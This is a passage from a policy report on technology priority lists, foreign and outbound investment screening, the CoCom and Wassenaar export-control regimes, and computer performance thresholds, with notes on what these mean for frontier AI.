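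According to a summary of the results by Stanford's SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, targeted companies received more subsidies labelled for innovation than the comparison group, but not more subsidies in total. They raised their research spending relative to their size, but neither their patents nor their total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) clearly increased.

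Officials may have shifted support from other purposes to research, and companies may have responded by doing more of it. Alternatively, officials and companies may have relabelled some of what they were already doing. The rise in research spending fits both explanations, since a company that wants an innovation subsidy has a reason to classify more of its costs as research. A rise in patents would have suggested that companies were doing more research, but unchanged patent numbers fit both explanations, because new research may not have led to patents yet.

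The comparison is also imperfect because targeted companies were already more productive and better subsidised before the plan, and the two groups might have changed differently without it. If the targeted companies had fewer easy improvements left, for example, the study could miss a real benefit.

The data also miss some of the plan's possible effects, because they exclude unlisted companies and count direct subsidies but not cheap loans or government purchases. Productivity may not have been Chinese leaders' main concern. A company can become less productive by replacing an imported component with a domestic one, but a government worried about foreign sanctions might still count the switch as a success. NNCTA warns that it can take 10 to 30 years or more to find out whether a technology policy has worked, and the study appeared seven years after the plan.

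*Picking Winners?*, a broader study by Branstetter, Li and Ren, reached a similar conclusion about productivity. It examined subsidies to listed companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that less productive companies tended to get more. Subsidies appeared to reduce later productivity growth, and those labelled for research and innovation did not increase it. Subsidies did raise employment in the year companies received them, which may be part of what local officials wanted.

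One study found that subsidies to listed companies tended to go to weaker ones, while the other found that the companies targeted by Made in China 2025 had been stronger than the comparison group. The plan may therefore have improved the choice of recipients, but it produced no measurable gain in productivity. Its clearest effect was to change what the subsidies were for, and no one has shown even that much for an American priority list.

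### What a listing could add for frontier AI

Companies already spend more on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, than on most listed technologies. The Pentagon's research request for fiscal 2026 was $112.9 billion, or 62% of the president's proposed federal research funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. That implies a total of about $182 billion across all fields. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

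Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses as well as data centres, and it isn't research spending, but the comparison gives a fair idea of what public money could do at the frontier. If a listing led Congress to add $100 million for training large models, that would be less than 0.05 per cent of Amazon's planned spending. Investors wouldn't learn much from the designation either, because they already know that AI is important. A government list might have helped more in the 1980s, by drawing attention to the rayon fibre that Pentagon officials overlooked.

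The same $100 million could matter a great deal in a neglected part of the field. If researchers in some branch of AI safety had $200 million a year between them, the grant would increase their funding by half. The 2026 strategy tells agencies to complement private investment and to contribute more where companies have less reason to pay, and its AI entry includes interpretability, control and security against attack. A company that publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models helps its competitors as much as itself, so it may invest less than the public would want. Developers still have reason to fund some of this work, because customers want reliable products. Officials would have to find out which problems companies are neglecting, and a heading as broad as "artificial intelligence and autonomy" doesn't help with that.

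Listing a technology could also help researchers in ways other than grants. Visas and scholarships would increase the number of people who can do the work, and the strategy asks agencies to open federal laboratories and computing facilities to more outside users. These measures might help a university group more than a modest grant would, since it can't match what companies pay for staff and chips.

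Being on a priority list is less certain to bring new money. NSF's computing directorate lost more than 5% of its budget between fiscal 2024 and 2026, even though AI was on all three of the lists that NNCTA compared. If Congress keeps the research account flat, money for a new AI safety programme will have to come from other research, possibly including other AI research.

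## Lists that trigger review of foreign investment

A list used to screen foreign investment can delay money that a company has already found. In the United States, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) gave some entries on export control lists this effect. Until then, foreign investors generally chose whether to notify CFIUS, the Treasury-led committee that reviews their deals, and its powers mostly covered deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA extended those powers to some minority stakes and made some filings compulsory.

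### From a control list to a filing

CFIUS regulations define "critical technologies" mainly by reference to export controls, which officials judged the most reliable way to identify them. FIRRMA did not require officials to write a new list. The definition covers the State Department's arms list, nuclear equipment, certain dangerous toxins and pathogens, and anything controlled under Section 1758. It also covers the many entries on the Commerce Control List that implement an international control agreement or exist to protect regional stability or prevent secret listening.

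The first compulsory filings depended on a second list, which named 27 industries. Under a pilot programme that began on 10 November 2018, investors had to file if the American company worked with a critical technology and belonged to one of those industries. Officials identified the industries by the codes that statisticians use to classify businesses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The programme's rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, generally required investors to file at least 45 days before the deal closed.

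In 2020 the Treasury dropped the industry list. Kelley Drye, a law firm, explains that the duty to file now depends on whether the company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor, or to certain people further up the investor's chain of ownership. The test is hypothetical, so investors may have to file even if the company doesn't plan to export the technology or show it to them. An investor's nationality also matters much more than it did before, because licence requirements vary by country.

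### A worked example

Suppose the Commerce Department lists a model under Section 1758 and requires a licence to export its weights anywhere except Canada, as it did for satellite-image software in 2020. The developer, a Boston start-up, then agrees to sell small stakes, each with a board seat, to an American fund, a Canadian fund and a Japanese fund.

The listing makes the weights a critical technology, and the board seats bring even these small stakes within the rules. The rules would not usually cover a foreign fund that bought shares without getting a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in how the company handles its technology.

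The American fund doesn't have to file. Neither does the Canadian fund, because the developer could send its weights to Canada without a licence. The developer would need a licence to send them to Japan, so the parties must file before the Japanese fund can invest. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the same test applies to anyone with a large enough voting interest in the investor. If a Japanese company held 40% of the votes in the Canadian fund, the fund's investment would need a filing too.

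The parties can begin with a declaration, a short form that CFIUS has 30 days to assess. If the committee asks for a full notice, it then has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take 135 days, plus the time needed to prepare the filings, so a start-up with four months of cash left might prefer an American investor.

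A control imposed by letter, such as the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026, might not create this duty, because it doesn't add an entry to a control list. A developer that publishes a model's weights may also escape the duty for that model, because the export rules don't cover published software.

### What the filings show

In 2025 CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations. Only 51 of the declarations were compulsory, and a separate rule on investors backed by foreign governments may have required some of those. The figure also excludes parties who had to file but submitted a full notice instead. Of the year's filings, 166 involved companies that work with critical technologies, so compulsory declarations made up less than a third of these.

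Investors have another reason to file. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government can't normally reopen it unless the parties gave false information or broke their promises. The committee has become more willing to give this assurance on the basis of a declaration. In 2019 it cleared 35 of 94 declarations and told the parties to another 32 that it could not reach a conclusion. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 and failed to reach a conclusion on only 11.

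Few deals end in a formal ban. The president issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, including two that prohibited deals notified in 2025. Investors abandoned seven other deals that year, either because CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve its security concerns or because they rejected the conditions it proposed. The prohibited and abandoned deals together made up about 4% of the year's notices. CFIUS cleared another 15 deals after the parties accepted conditions, which can include limits on who sees technical information.

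Delay is more common. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that parties withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023. Most withdrawals came after CFIUS told the parties that their deal posed a security risk, and refiling gave them more time to consider CFIUS's terms. Refiling also means that one difficult deal can appear in the statistics as two or three notices.

The filings can't show how many investors stayed away because they expected a refusal. They also omit deals that perhaps should have come before CFIUS. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of potential cases, looked into 90 and requested filings for nine.

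### Chinese investment before and after 2018

Chinese investors submitted 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country, but some were refilings of the same deal. When each deal is counted once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada rank highest. Only eight filings from Chinese investors involved critical technology companies, compared with 20 from Japanese investors and 16 from French ones. The law may have discouraged Chinese investors from buying into these companies, but they also had other reasons not to invest.

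China began tightening controls on money leaving the country in late 2016. Chinese direct investment in the United States then fell steeply, and much of the fall came before the pilot programme began. American screening had also become tougher before Congress changed the law. Across all countries, parties withdrew 12% of notices during investigations in 2016 and 30% in 2017. The share fell back to 13% in 2019, the pilot programme's first full year, perhaps because the buyers most likely to run into trouble had stopped trying. Anyone who simply compared Chinese investment before and after 2018 would therefore wrongly attribute to FIRRMA a decline that was already under way, along with the effects of the trade war that began that year.

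A comparison group could remove some of these effects, but the choice of group matters. Comparing Chinese investment in critical technology companies with Chinese investment in other American businesses would understate FIRRMA's effect if those businesses included hotels. Beijing singled out foreign property, hotels and sports clubs for restriction in 2017, so Chinese purchases of American hotels would have fallen even without FIRRMA. Comparing Chinese with Japanese investors in the same technologies avoids that problem, but it can't separate the law's effect from that of the wider break between Washington and Beijing.

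A better test would compare companies working with critical technologies inside and outside the pilot programme's 27 industries. Foreign investors had to file only if the company was in one of those industries, but both groups of companies faced the same Chinese capital controls and political climate. The comparison would still be imperfect, because officials presumably picked industries that already worried them. The industry requirement also lasted less than two years, and the pandemic disrupted the last few months.

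Even a reliable estimate of the fall in Chinese investment would not show how much funding American companies lost. Suppose a start-up is raising $20 million, including $5 million from a Chinese venture fund, and the fund pulls out to avoid a review. If American investors put in an extra $4 million, Chinese venture investment falls by $5 million but the start-up loses only $1 million. Replacement money is probably easiest to find in popular fields such as AI, so a company in a less popular field might lose the whole $5 million.

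### The United Kingdom's list of 17 areas

Britain has a list written specifically for screening investment. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers, whether British or foreign, must notify the UK Government of certain acquisitions of control in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, and get approval before completing them. A deal completed without that approval is legally void. The list describes what companies do, so it can cover a British AI developer even if none of its models are subject to export controls.

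This approach catches many more deals. The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The total was 46% higher than two years earlier. The law firm Bristows reports that officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and called in 54 of them (4.4%) for closer examination, along with six that nobody had notified. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) notes that final orders, which block a deal or impose conditions, fell from 17 to nine.

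| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 notices and 140 declarations | 1,324 notifications |
| Known to be mandatory | 51 declarations | 1,135 |
| Closer examination | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Blocked by order | 2 | 1 |

Britain received almost four times as many filings as the United States but intervened in fewer deals. Its list isn't necessarily too broad, because officials may need to see many harmless deals to find a dangerous one, and defence accounted for 58% of the notifications. But most buyers had to wait for approval of deals that officials did not want to change. The government has proposed narrowing the mandatory category for AI and widening it for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

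### American investment in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts some outbound investment. In August 2023 President Biden ordered controls on investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. Americans must report some deals and are barred from others. Investors must work out for themselves which category a deal belongs in, whereas CFIUS examines individual deals and can negotiate conditions.

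For AI, the answer depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computation went into training it. The rules prohibit investment in developers of AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, whatever its size. Other systems can fall under the rules because of their training compute:

| Training compute | Consequence for the American investor |
|---|---|
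| More than 10²³ operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10²⁵ operations, on any data | May not invest |

An American venture fund could invest in a Chinese company that trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, mainly on ordinary text, but would have to report the deal. The fund could not invest if the model had learned mainly from protein sequences. In its 2024 proposal, the Treasury considered requiring notification at 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, according to the National Law Review. It chose the lowest level, which covered the most deals. Investors also have to report deals involving smaller systems with certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

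The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. An American could therefore buy shares in a large Chinese technology company on a stock exchange, even if a private investment in a start-up with a similar AI model would be illegal.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. That number covers semiconductors as well as AI, and it does not show how many deals the prohibitions stopped. Comparing investment before and after January 2025 wouldn't show this either, because investors had almost 17 months' warning and may have changed their plans early.

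The amount of investment lost may also be a poor measure of the programme's success. Officials were partly worried about the less tangible help that often comes with American investment, such as a well-known venture firm introducing a young company to customers and experienced managers. If a Chinese fund replaced every dollar but could not offer the same help, the rules would still have achieved part of their purpose.

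Companies can also relocate to avoid review. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) recounts that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that relocated to Singapore. If other start-ups did the same, recorded American investment in China would fall even though American investors were still funding the same engineers.

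Congress gave the programme a permanent legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It also extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government remained in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

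On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would drop the compute thresholds. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". Rhodium Group reads the change as an admission that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. It adds that the definition would cover anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars.

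The proposal would also tighten the test of where a company is based, so that it could no longer escape the rules just by moving its headquarters. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The existing thresholds remain in force until then, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

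A flat ban would be simpler to apply, since investors would not have to find out how much computation a Chinese start-up had used. But it would also end most notifications about AI deals, which help officials see which Chinese developers Americans are backing.

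## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: control lists agreed between states

When Americans are barred from investing in a Chinese company, investors from other countries can take their place. Export controls have the same weakness, because foreign suppliers can replace American ones. For 45 years the United States and its allies dealt with this problem by agreeing on what none of them would sell to the communist world.

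### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials began planning the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in the late 1940s, and the allies agreed on its form in November 1949. It started work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by the end of 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the total to 17. Members controlled sales to the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China.

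CoCom had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. A CIA note called it a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to debate it, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it in public.

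CoCom members kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. They seldom argued about the first two. The industrial list had three parts: embargoed items, which members agreed not to sell without CoCom's permission; items they could sell up to a fixed quantity; and a few items they could sell if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in late 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and was 149 in 1976. Researchers reconstructed these counts from interviews and from national lists that some members published, because the CoCom list itself was secret.

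A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow first asked its own government. If the government supported the sale, it took the case to CoCom in Paris, where delegates met every week and any member could block the sale. In 1977 members considered 1,087 of these requests. They approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were still pending or had been withdrawn. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases, but it also submitted the most requests, about half of the total in the late 1970s, probably because its companies led the world in computers.

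The small number of rejections probably understates the veto's effect, because governments had little reason to submit requests that were sure to fail and could withdraw any that ran into trouble. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved.

CoCom could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale, although a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. Governments more often kept an awkward case out of CoCom. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with the other governments directly.

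### Why the allies stayed

At first the United States had money to offer. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The government never carried out the threat, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than American aid.

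The allies stayed in CoCom for almost another 40 years, which suggests that they had reasons of their own. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology because it could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons. Some German officials also valued CoCom because they thought it made Japan more careful about selling to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the list as a reason to refuse when Moscow or Beijing wanted to buy something with an obvious military use.

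This support had limits. One French official told OTA, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter." American executives suspected European and Japanese competitors of evading the rules, and the French suspected Americans of delaying other countries' exports to win the business themselves, though neither side had much proof.

A National Academies panel reviewed the system in a 1987 study, *Balancing the National Interest*. Its chapter *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* found that no ally seriously disputed the military danger of selling leading dual-use technology to the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the allies had agreed to stop making exceptions for Soviet buyers. They had also settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

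The allies disagreed much more when Washington used controls to punish Soviet political behaviour, as it did with its embargo on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. They also resented American re-export rules, which required a French company, for example, to get Washington's permission before reselling certain American goods. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce these rules. Independent foreign companies submitted only about 10% of the re-export applications to the Commerce Department, and American companies and their foreign affiliates submitted the rest.

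### Did the embargo hold back Soviet technology?

The Soviet Union was behind in technology. In *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a National Academies panel put the gap at about five to ten years for most dual-use technology in 1987 and saw no sign that it was closing. A second panel gave much the same estimate in 1991. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA estimated in 1986 that Soviet semiconductors were eight or nine years behind American ones.

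It is harder to say how much of the gap was due to CoCom. The embargo clearly made technology more expensive for the Soviets. Intelligence sources estimated that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for dual-use goods they obtained illegally. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year, which probably meant delays. Nobody knows how much those delays affected Soviet weapons.

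*Cold War Computer Arms Race* presents the computer embargo as part of an effective American strategy, in which allied controls put the Soviets at a disadvantage and the United States then demonstrated what its computerised weapons could do. The CIA, however, judged that export controls were only "possibly" a cause of the Soviet lag in semiconductors and put more of the blame on poor production and management.

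Central planning gave Soviet managers a good reason to avoid new technology. They had to meet short-term production quotas, and a factory that stopped to install a new process might miss them. Secrecy also kept laboratories from learning about each other's work. Merton reports that Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, but years later a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand. An embargo on photocopiers would have done little to hold those offices back further.

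Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, make a broader case for this explanation. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the Soviet Union never caught up. They also note that studies designed to measure the effect of controls found no substantial evidence that it was large. The timing is weak evidence, though, because CoCom still embargoed many computers in the 1970s, so the period doesn't show how quickly the Soviet Union would have caught up without the embargo.

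Soviet weapons are a better comparison. The embargo was aimed at the military, yet many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as those in the West. Defence projects got the best equipment and first choice of scientists, including civilian ones. If the embargo had been the main obstacle, the military should have fared worse than civilian industry. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet spies also concentrated on weapons, and Western weapons often used older technology than commercial products did. But it suggests that Soviet organisation mattered more than CoCom.

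The two causes could also reinforce each other. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that CoCom unintentionally led the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers. By the time their engineers had copied a Western machine, its maker was probably selling a better one. The National Academies panel thought this dependence on outdated Western equipment might have preserved or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. So CoCom probably added to the lag, but there is no good estimate of how many years it added.

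### What got through

In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence a large collection of documents on how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. They showed that between 1976 and 1980 Soviet agencies had fully met more than 3,500 requirements for equipment and documents, about half the total. Soviet officials estimated that roughly 70% of the items they obtained were subject to Western export controls.

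The 70% figure doesn't measure how often the controls failed. Soviet agencies had most reason to use spies and smugglers for items they could not simply buy, so controlled items would have made up much of what they obtained this way even if most attempts failed. The officials who wrote the documents may also have exaggerated their success to impress their superiors. The share stayed about the same from 1981 to 1985, when Western controls were tighter, but it can't show whether the total amount of controlled technology the agencies obtained rose or fell.

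Espionage did the most damage, according to senior Western intelligence officials, and export controls could do little about it. The next most damaging method was diversion, which meant buying goods legally in one country and secretly shipping them on through others. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, reportedly had more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States at one point. In 1983 his companies bought seven large VAX computers, which were useful for designing microchips, and tried to send them to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it arrived.

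The most notorious sale involved machine tools. According to *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 study, the Soviet Union acquired several nine-axis milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine Company in late 1983 and early 1984. Milling machines cut metal, and nine axes of movement let them cut very complicated shapes. The Norwegian company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the computerised controls and software. Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines and ships much harder for the US Navy to detect.

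Merton puts the sale at $17 million and the most widely quoted estimate of the damage at $30 billion. That estimate depended mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines, which Merton considers hyperbole. Even a small fraction of the estimated damage would have far exceeded the value of the sale. Congress responded in 1988 by ordering that companies convicted of similar sales be barred from the American market for two to five years.

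### What the controls cost

The 1987 study is best known for estimating that controls cost American companies $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced US employment by 188,000 jobs. Finan made the calculation for the panel in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*.

| Component | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 | Extrapolated from one type of product |
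| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | Assumed share of the market |
| Administration | 0.5 | Survey of exporters |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 | Typical research budgets as a share of sales |
| Licences denied | 0.5 | Value of the refused exports |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | Typical profit margin |

The largest loss Finan found, between 7% and 12% of sales, was in analytic instruments, which scientists use to find out what a sample contains. The United States had first loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the shared rules on these instruments. This let Finan separate the effect of American policy from that of CoCom.

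Finan took 10% and applied it to everything that American companies exported to CoCom countries other than Canada under individual licences. For other Western destinations, Finan adjusted the rate using a qualitative score. Exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments, got half the rate, and related exports that needed no specific approval got a tenth. The job losses followed from the two lines for lost exports:

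$7.3 billion × 25,800 jobs per $1 billion ≈ 188,000 jobs

Finan's method would have given about 143,000 jobs at 7% and about 219,000 at 12%. Even that range assumes that controls affected computers and aircraft parts in the same way as analytic instruments. Finan saw no clear reason to think the instruments were unusual, but called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Finan thought the estimate was too low, partly because it left out customers who stopped trusting American suppliers. But it also counts some money twice, because the lost sales would have funded some of the lost research and produced some of the lost profits. A lost sale is also not a complete loss to the economy, since the workers might have made something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* later warned that lost sales alone were probably an inaccurate measure of the burden.

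Despite these problems, the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* described the whole $9.3 billion total as lost sales. It also reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, had denounced the study and its authors.

The Pentagon had estimated the benefits itself in 1985. Its experts selected 79 applications, most of which the government had rejected, and calculated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $500 million and $1 billion a year. They did not check whether Soviet buyers could get the same technology elsewhere or knew how to use it. The Pentagon's report also put the total cost of Soviet acquisitions at $20 billion to $50 billion a year, and the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated this figure. The National Academies panel found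 nothing in the report to support the figure, and the Pentagon did not provide the data when the panel asked.

### A shorter list

About four-fifths of the lost exports in Finan's estimate would have gone to Western countries, and the losses were greatest for less sensitive goods. In a sample of licence applications, 90% were for exports outside the communist bloc, and a third were for items that CoCom members could sell even to the Soviet bloc without asking one another. A US Customs officer stationed abroad told the panel that officers spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

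The panel still found a "compelling justification" for controls, but wanted governments to concentrate on fewer items. Its members included a former defence secretary and a former Air Force chief of staff, so its advice probably did not just reflect exporters' interests. It proposed a common barrier against the Soviet bloc and much freer trade among the countries behind that barrier. It also wanted some entries to expire unless members agreed to renew them, and wanted to stop a single country from being able to keep an item on the list. Members that disagreed with an entry tended to enforce it badly, which made the rest of the list less credible.

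A shorter list became easier to accept after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989 and the new governments in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia said they were willing to stop Western technology from passing to the Soviet Union. In 1990 CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers, which Soviet buyers could already get legally from companies in Taiwan and South Korea. In 1991 members replaced the industrial list with a much shorter "core list". The Heritage Foundation had warned that a revised list might neglect strategically significant technology.

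The change did not show how much the old list had held back Soviet industry. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and its economy was in turmoil before and after, so no one could isolate the effect of the new rules.

### What changed with Wassenaar

According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's members had decided by 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. They began negotiating a replacement for CoCom, which closed on 31 March 1994. Governments agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, with Russia among its founders.

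Wassenaar members agree on shared control lists, as CoCom members did, but they cannot veto each other's exports. In 1985, a French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow needed the consent of France and every other CoCom member. Today, France can approve a French company's sale of a listed machine tool to China even if the United States objects. Members are supposed to tell each other about certain sales and refusals, but one government's refusal does not bind the rest.

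| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Matching controls since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to list? | All members together | All members together | Each government |
| Who approves an export? | The exporter's government and, for embargoed items, all other members | The exporter's government | The exporter's government |
| What is Russia's position? | A target, as part of the Soviet Union | A member | Outside the group |

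For many years, Wassenaar members could still agree to add technologies, and in 2013 they added hacking tools known as intrusion software. Russia has blocked several major additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The need for unanimity, which made it hard to remove entries from CoCom's list, has made it hard to add them to Wassenaar's, because Russia can vote on the list even though other members want to keep technology from it.

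The other members can't easily remove Russia. WorldECR (2024) cites an analysis that found Russia would neither leave nor vote for its own expulsion, and that it values being able to veto proposals that might harm its interests. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that the United States, the European Union and other supporters of Ukraine have meanwhile used the international lists to help decide what not to sell to Russia.

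Despite the deadlock, members have continued to make small updates to the control lists. SIPRI notes that they also used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that several of them later adopted on their own. No proposal for a replacement body has attracted much support.

### Matching national controls

Governments can get around a Russian veto by writing the same entries into their national laws. On 6 September 2024, the US Commerce Department introduced a system that rewards them for doing this. American companies can export certain emerging technologies without applying for a licence if the destination has equivalent controls. The system covers 24 technologies, including some used in quantum computing and chipmaking. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts 11 countries that had introduced or announced similar controls, including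 Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

Suppose a laboratory in Japan wants an American cooling system for a quantum computer. If Japan has an equivalent control, the American company can ship the system under the exception. A laboratory in a country without one would have to wait for a licence. The exception gives governments a practical reason to join and removes some of the paperwork between allies that the National Academies complained about in 1987.

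The European Union had a further problem, because its members could adopt different national lists. In 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, their cooling systems, some chipmaking machines and other items to the EU-wide control list. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology organisation, cites a report that this was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

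In September 2026 the Commission updated the list again, adding some advanced computing chips, along with equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, according to the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update combined 2025 decisions by Wassenaar and two other international groups with further commitments by EU members. Britain's next amendments to its control lists were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the government's announcement.

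This approach is faster than waiting for Russia to agree, but it has some of CoCom's weaknesses. Each government interprets its own rules and decides how strictly to enforce them, so two governments with identical entries on their lists can reach different decisions about the same machine. Governments also have to keep their lists aligned as technology changes, without a single text that binds them.

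Governments also have to agree on which buyers to restrict. Matching lists had not settled that question by July 2026, when Chen and Tozzi's *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* was still urging the United States to rally its partners to keep important chipmaking equipment from China. Others doubt that controls will be enough even if governments agree. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes an analysis by the research institute IISS, which concludes that restrictions alone won't determine who leads in quantum technology and that governments must also invest in the companies that make it.

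### When a shared list can slow the spread of technology

CoCom had the best chance of delaying a technology when few countries outside the group could make it. The National Academies panel thought this might be the only case in which control was practical. Neutral countries were often willing to stop resale of goods from CoCom members but mostly refused to restrict their own products.

Suppliers also needed to see the same threat. CoCom members disagreed about thousands of individual sales, but they all had reason to fear the Soviet military, and this kept them cooperating long after American aid had lost its influence. Wassenaar members have no common adversary, so they can agree in principle that a technology is dangerous and still sell it to countries that other members distrust.

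Finally, the item had to be hard to copy. Like the Bucy report, the National Academies panel argued that engineers would usually learn little from a finished product, such as a smuggled microchip. Even American companies, with full access to the process, needed considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign factories. Toshiba's milling machines were closer to the "keystone" equipment that the Bucy report recommended controlling. A handful was enough to produce propellers in quantity, and the Soviet Union didn't need to know how to build the machines.

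Documents were even harder to contain than equipment such as milling machines, because Soviet agencies could copy them as often as they liked. The agencies reportedly spent more than 50,000 roubles, or over $70,000 at the 1980 rate, to get papers on the control system of the American space shuttle.

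## Performance thresholds for computers, 1979 to today

Since 1979, the United States has limited the speed of the computers its companies can export, according to IT World Canada. Computers are harder to describe in a regulation than a nine-axis milling machine, whose description will still hold decades later. A computer's sensitivity depends mostly on its speed, and a speed that is exceptional this year may be ordinary in three. The export limits are the closest precedent for a compute threshold on AI models, although they count the operations a machine can perform each second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

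Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed explicit approval, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Personal computers made that impractical. In January 1985 the Commerce Department let companies export models such as the IBM PC-XT freely.

Supercomputers stayed under export controls. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, and at first they worked from an unpublished list of about ten machines. Manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed replacing the list with a performance threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. Companies could plan around a published threshold, but officials would have to keep changing it.

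### Counting theoretical operations

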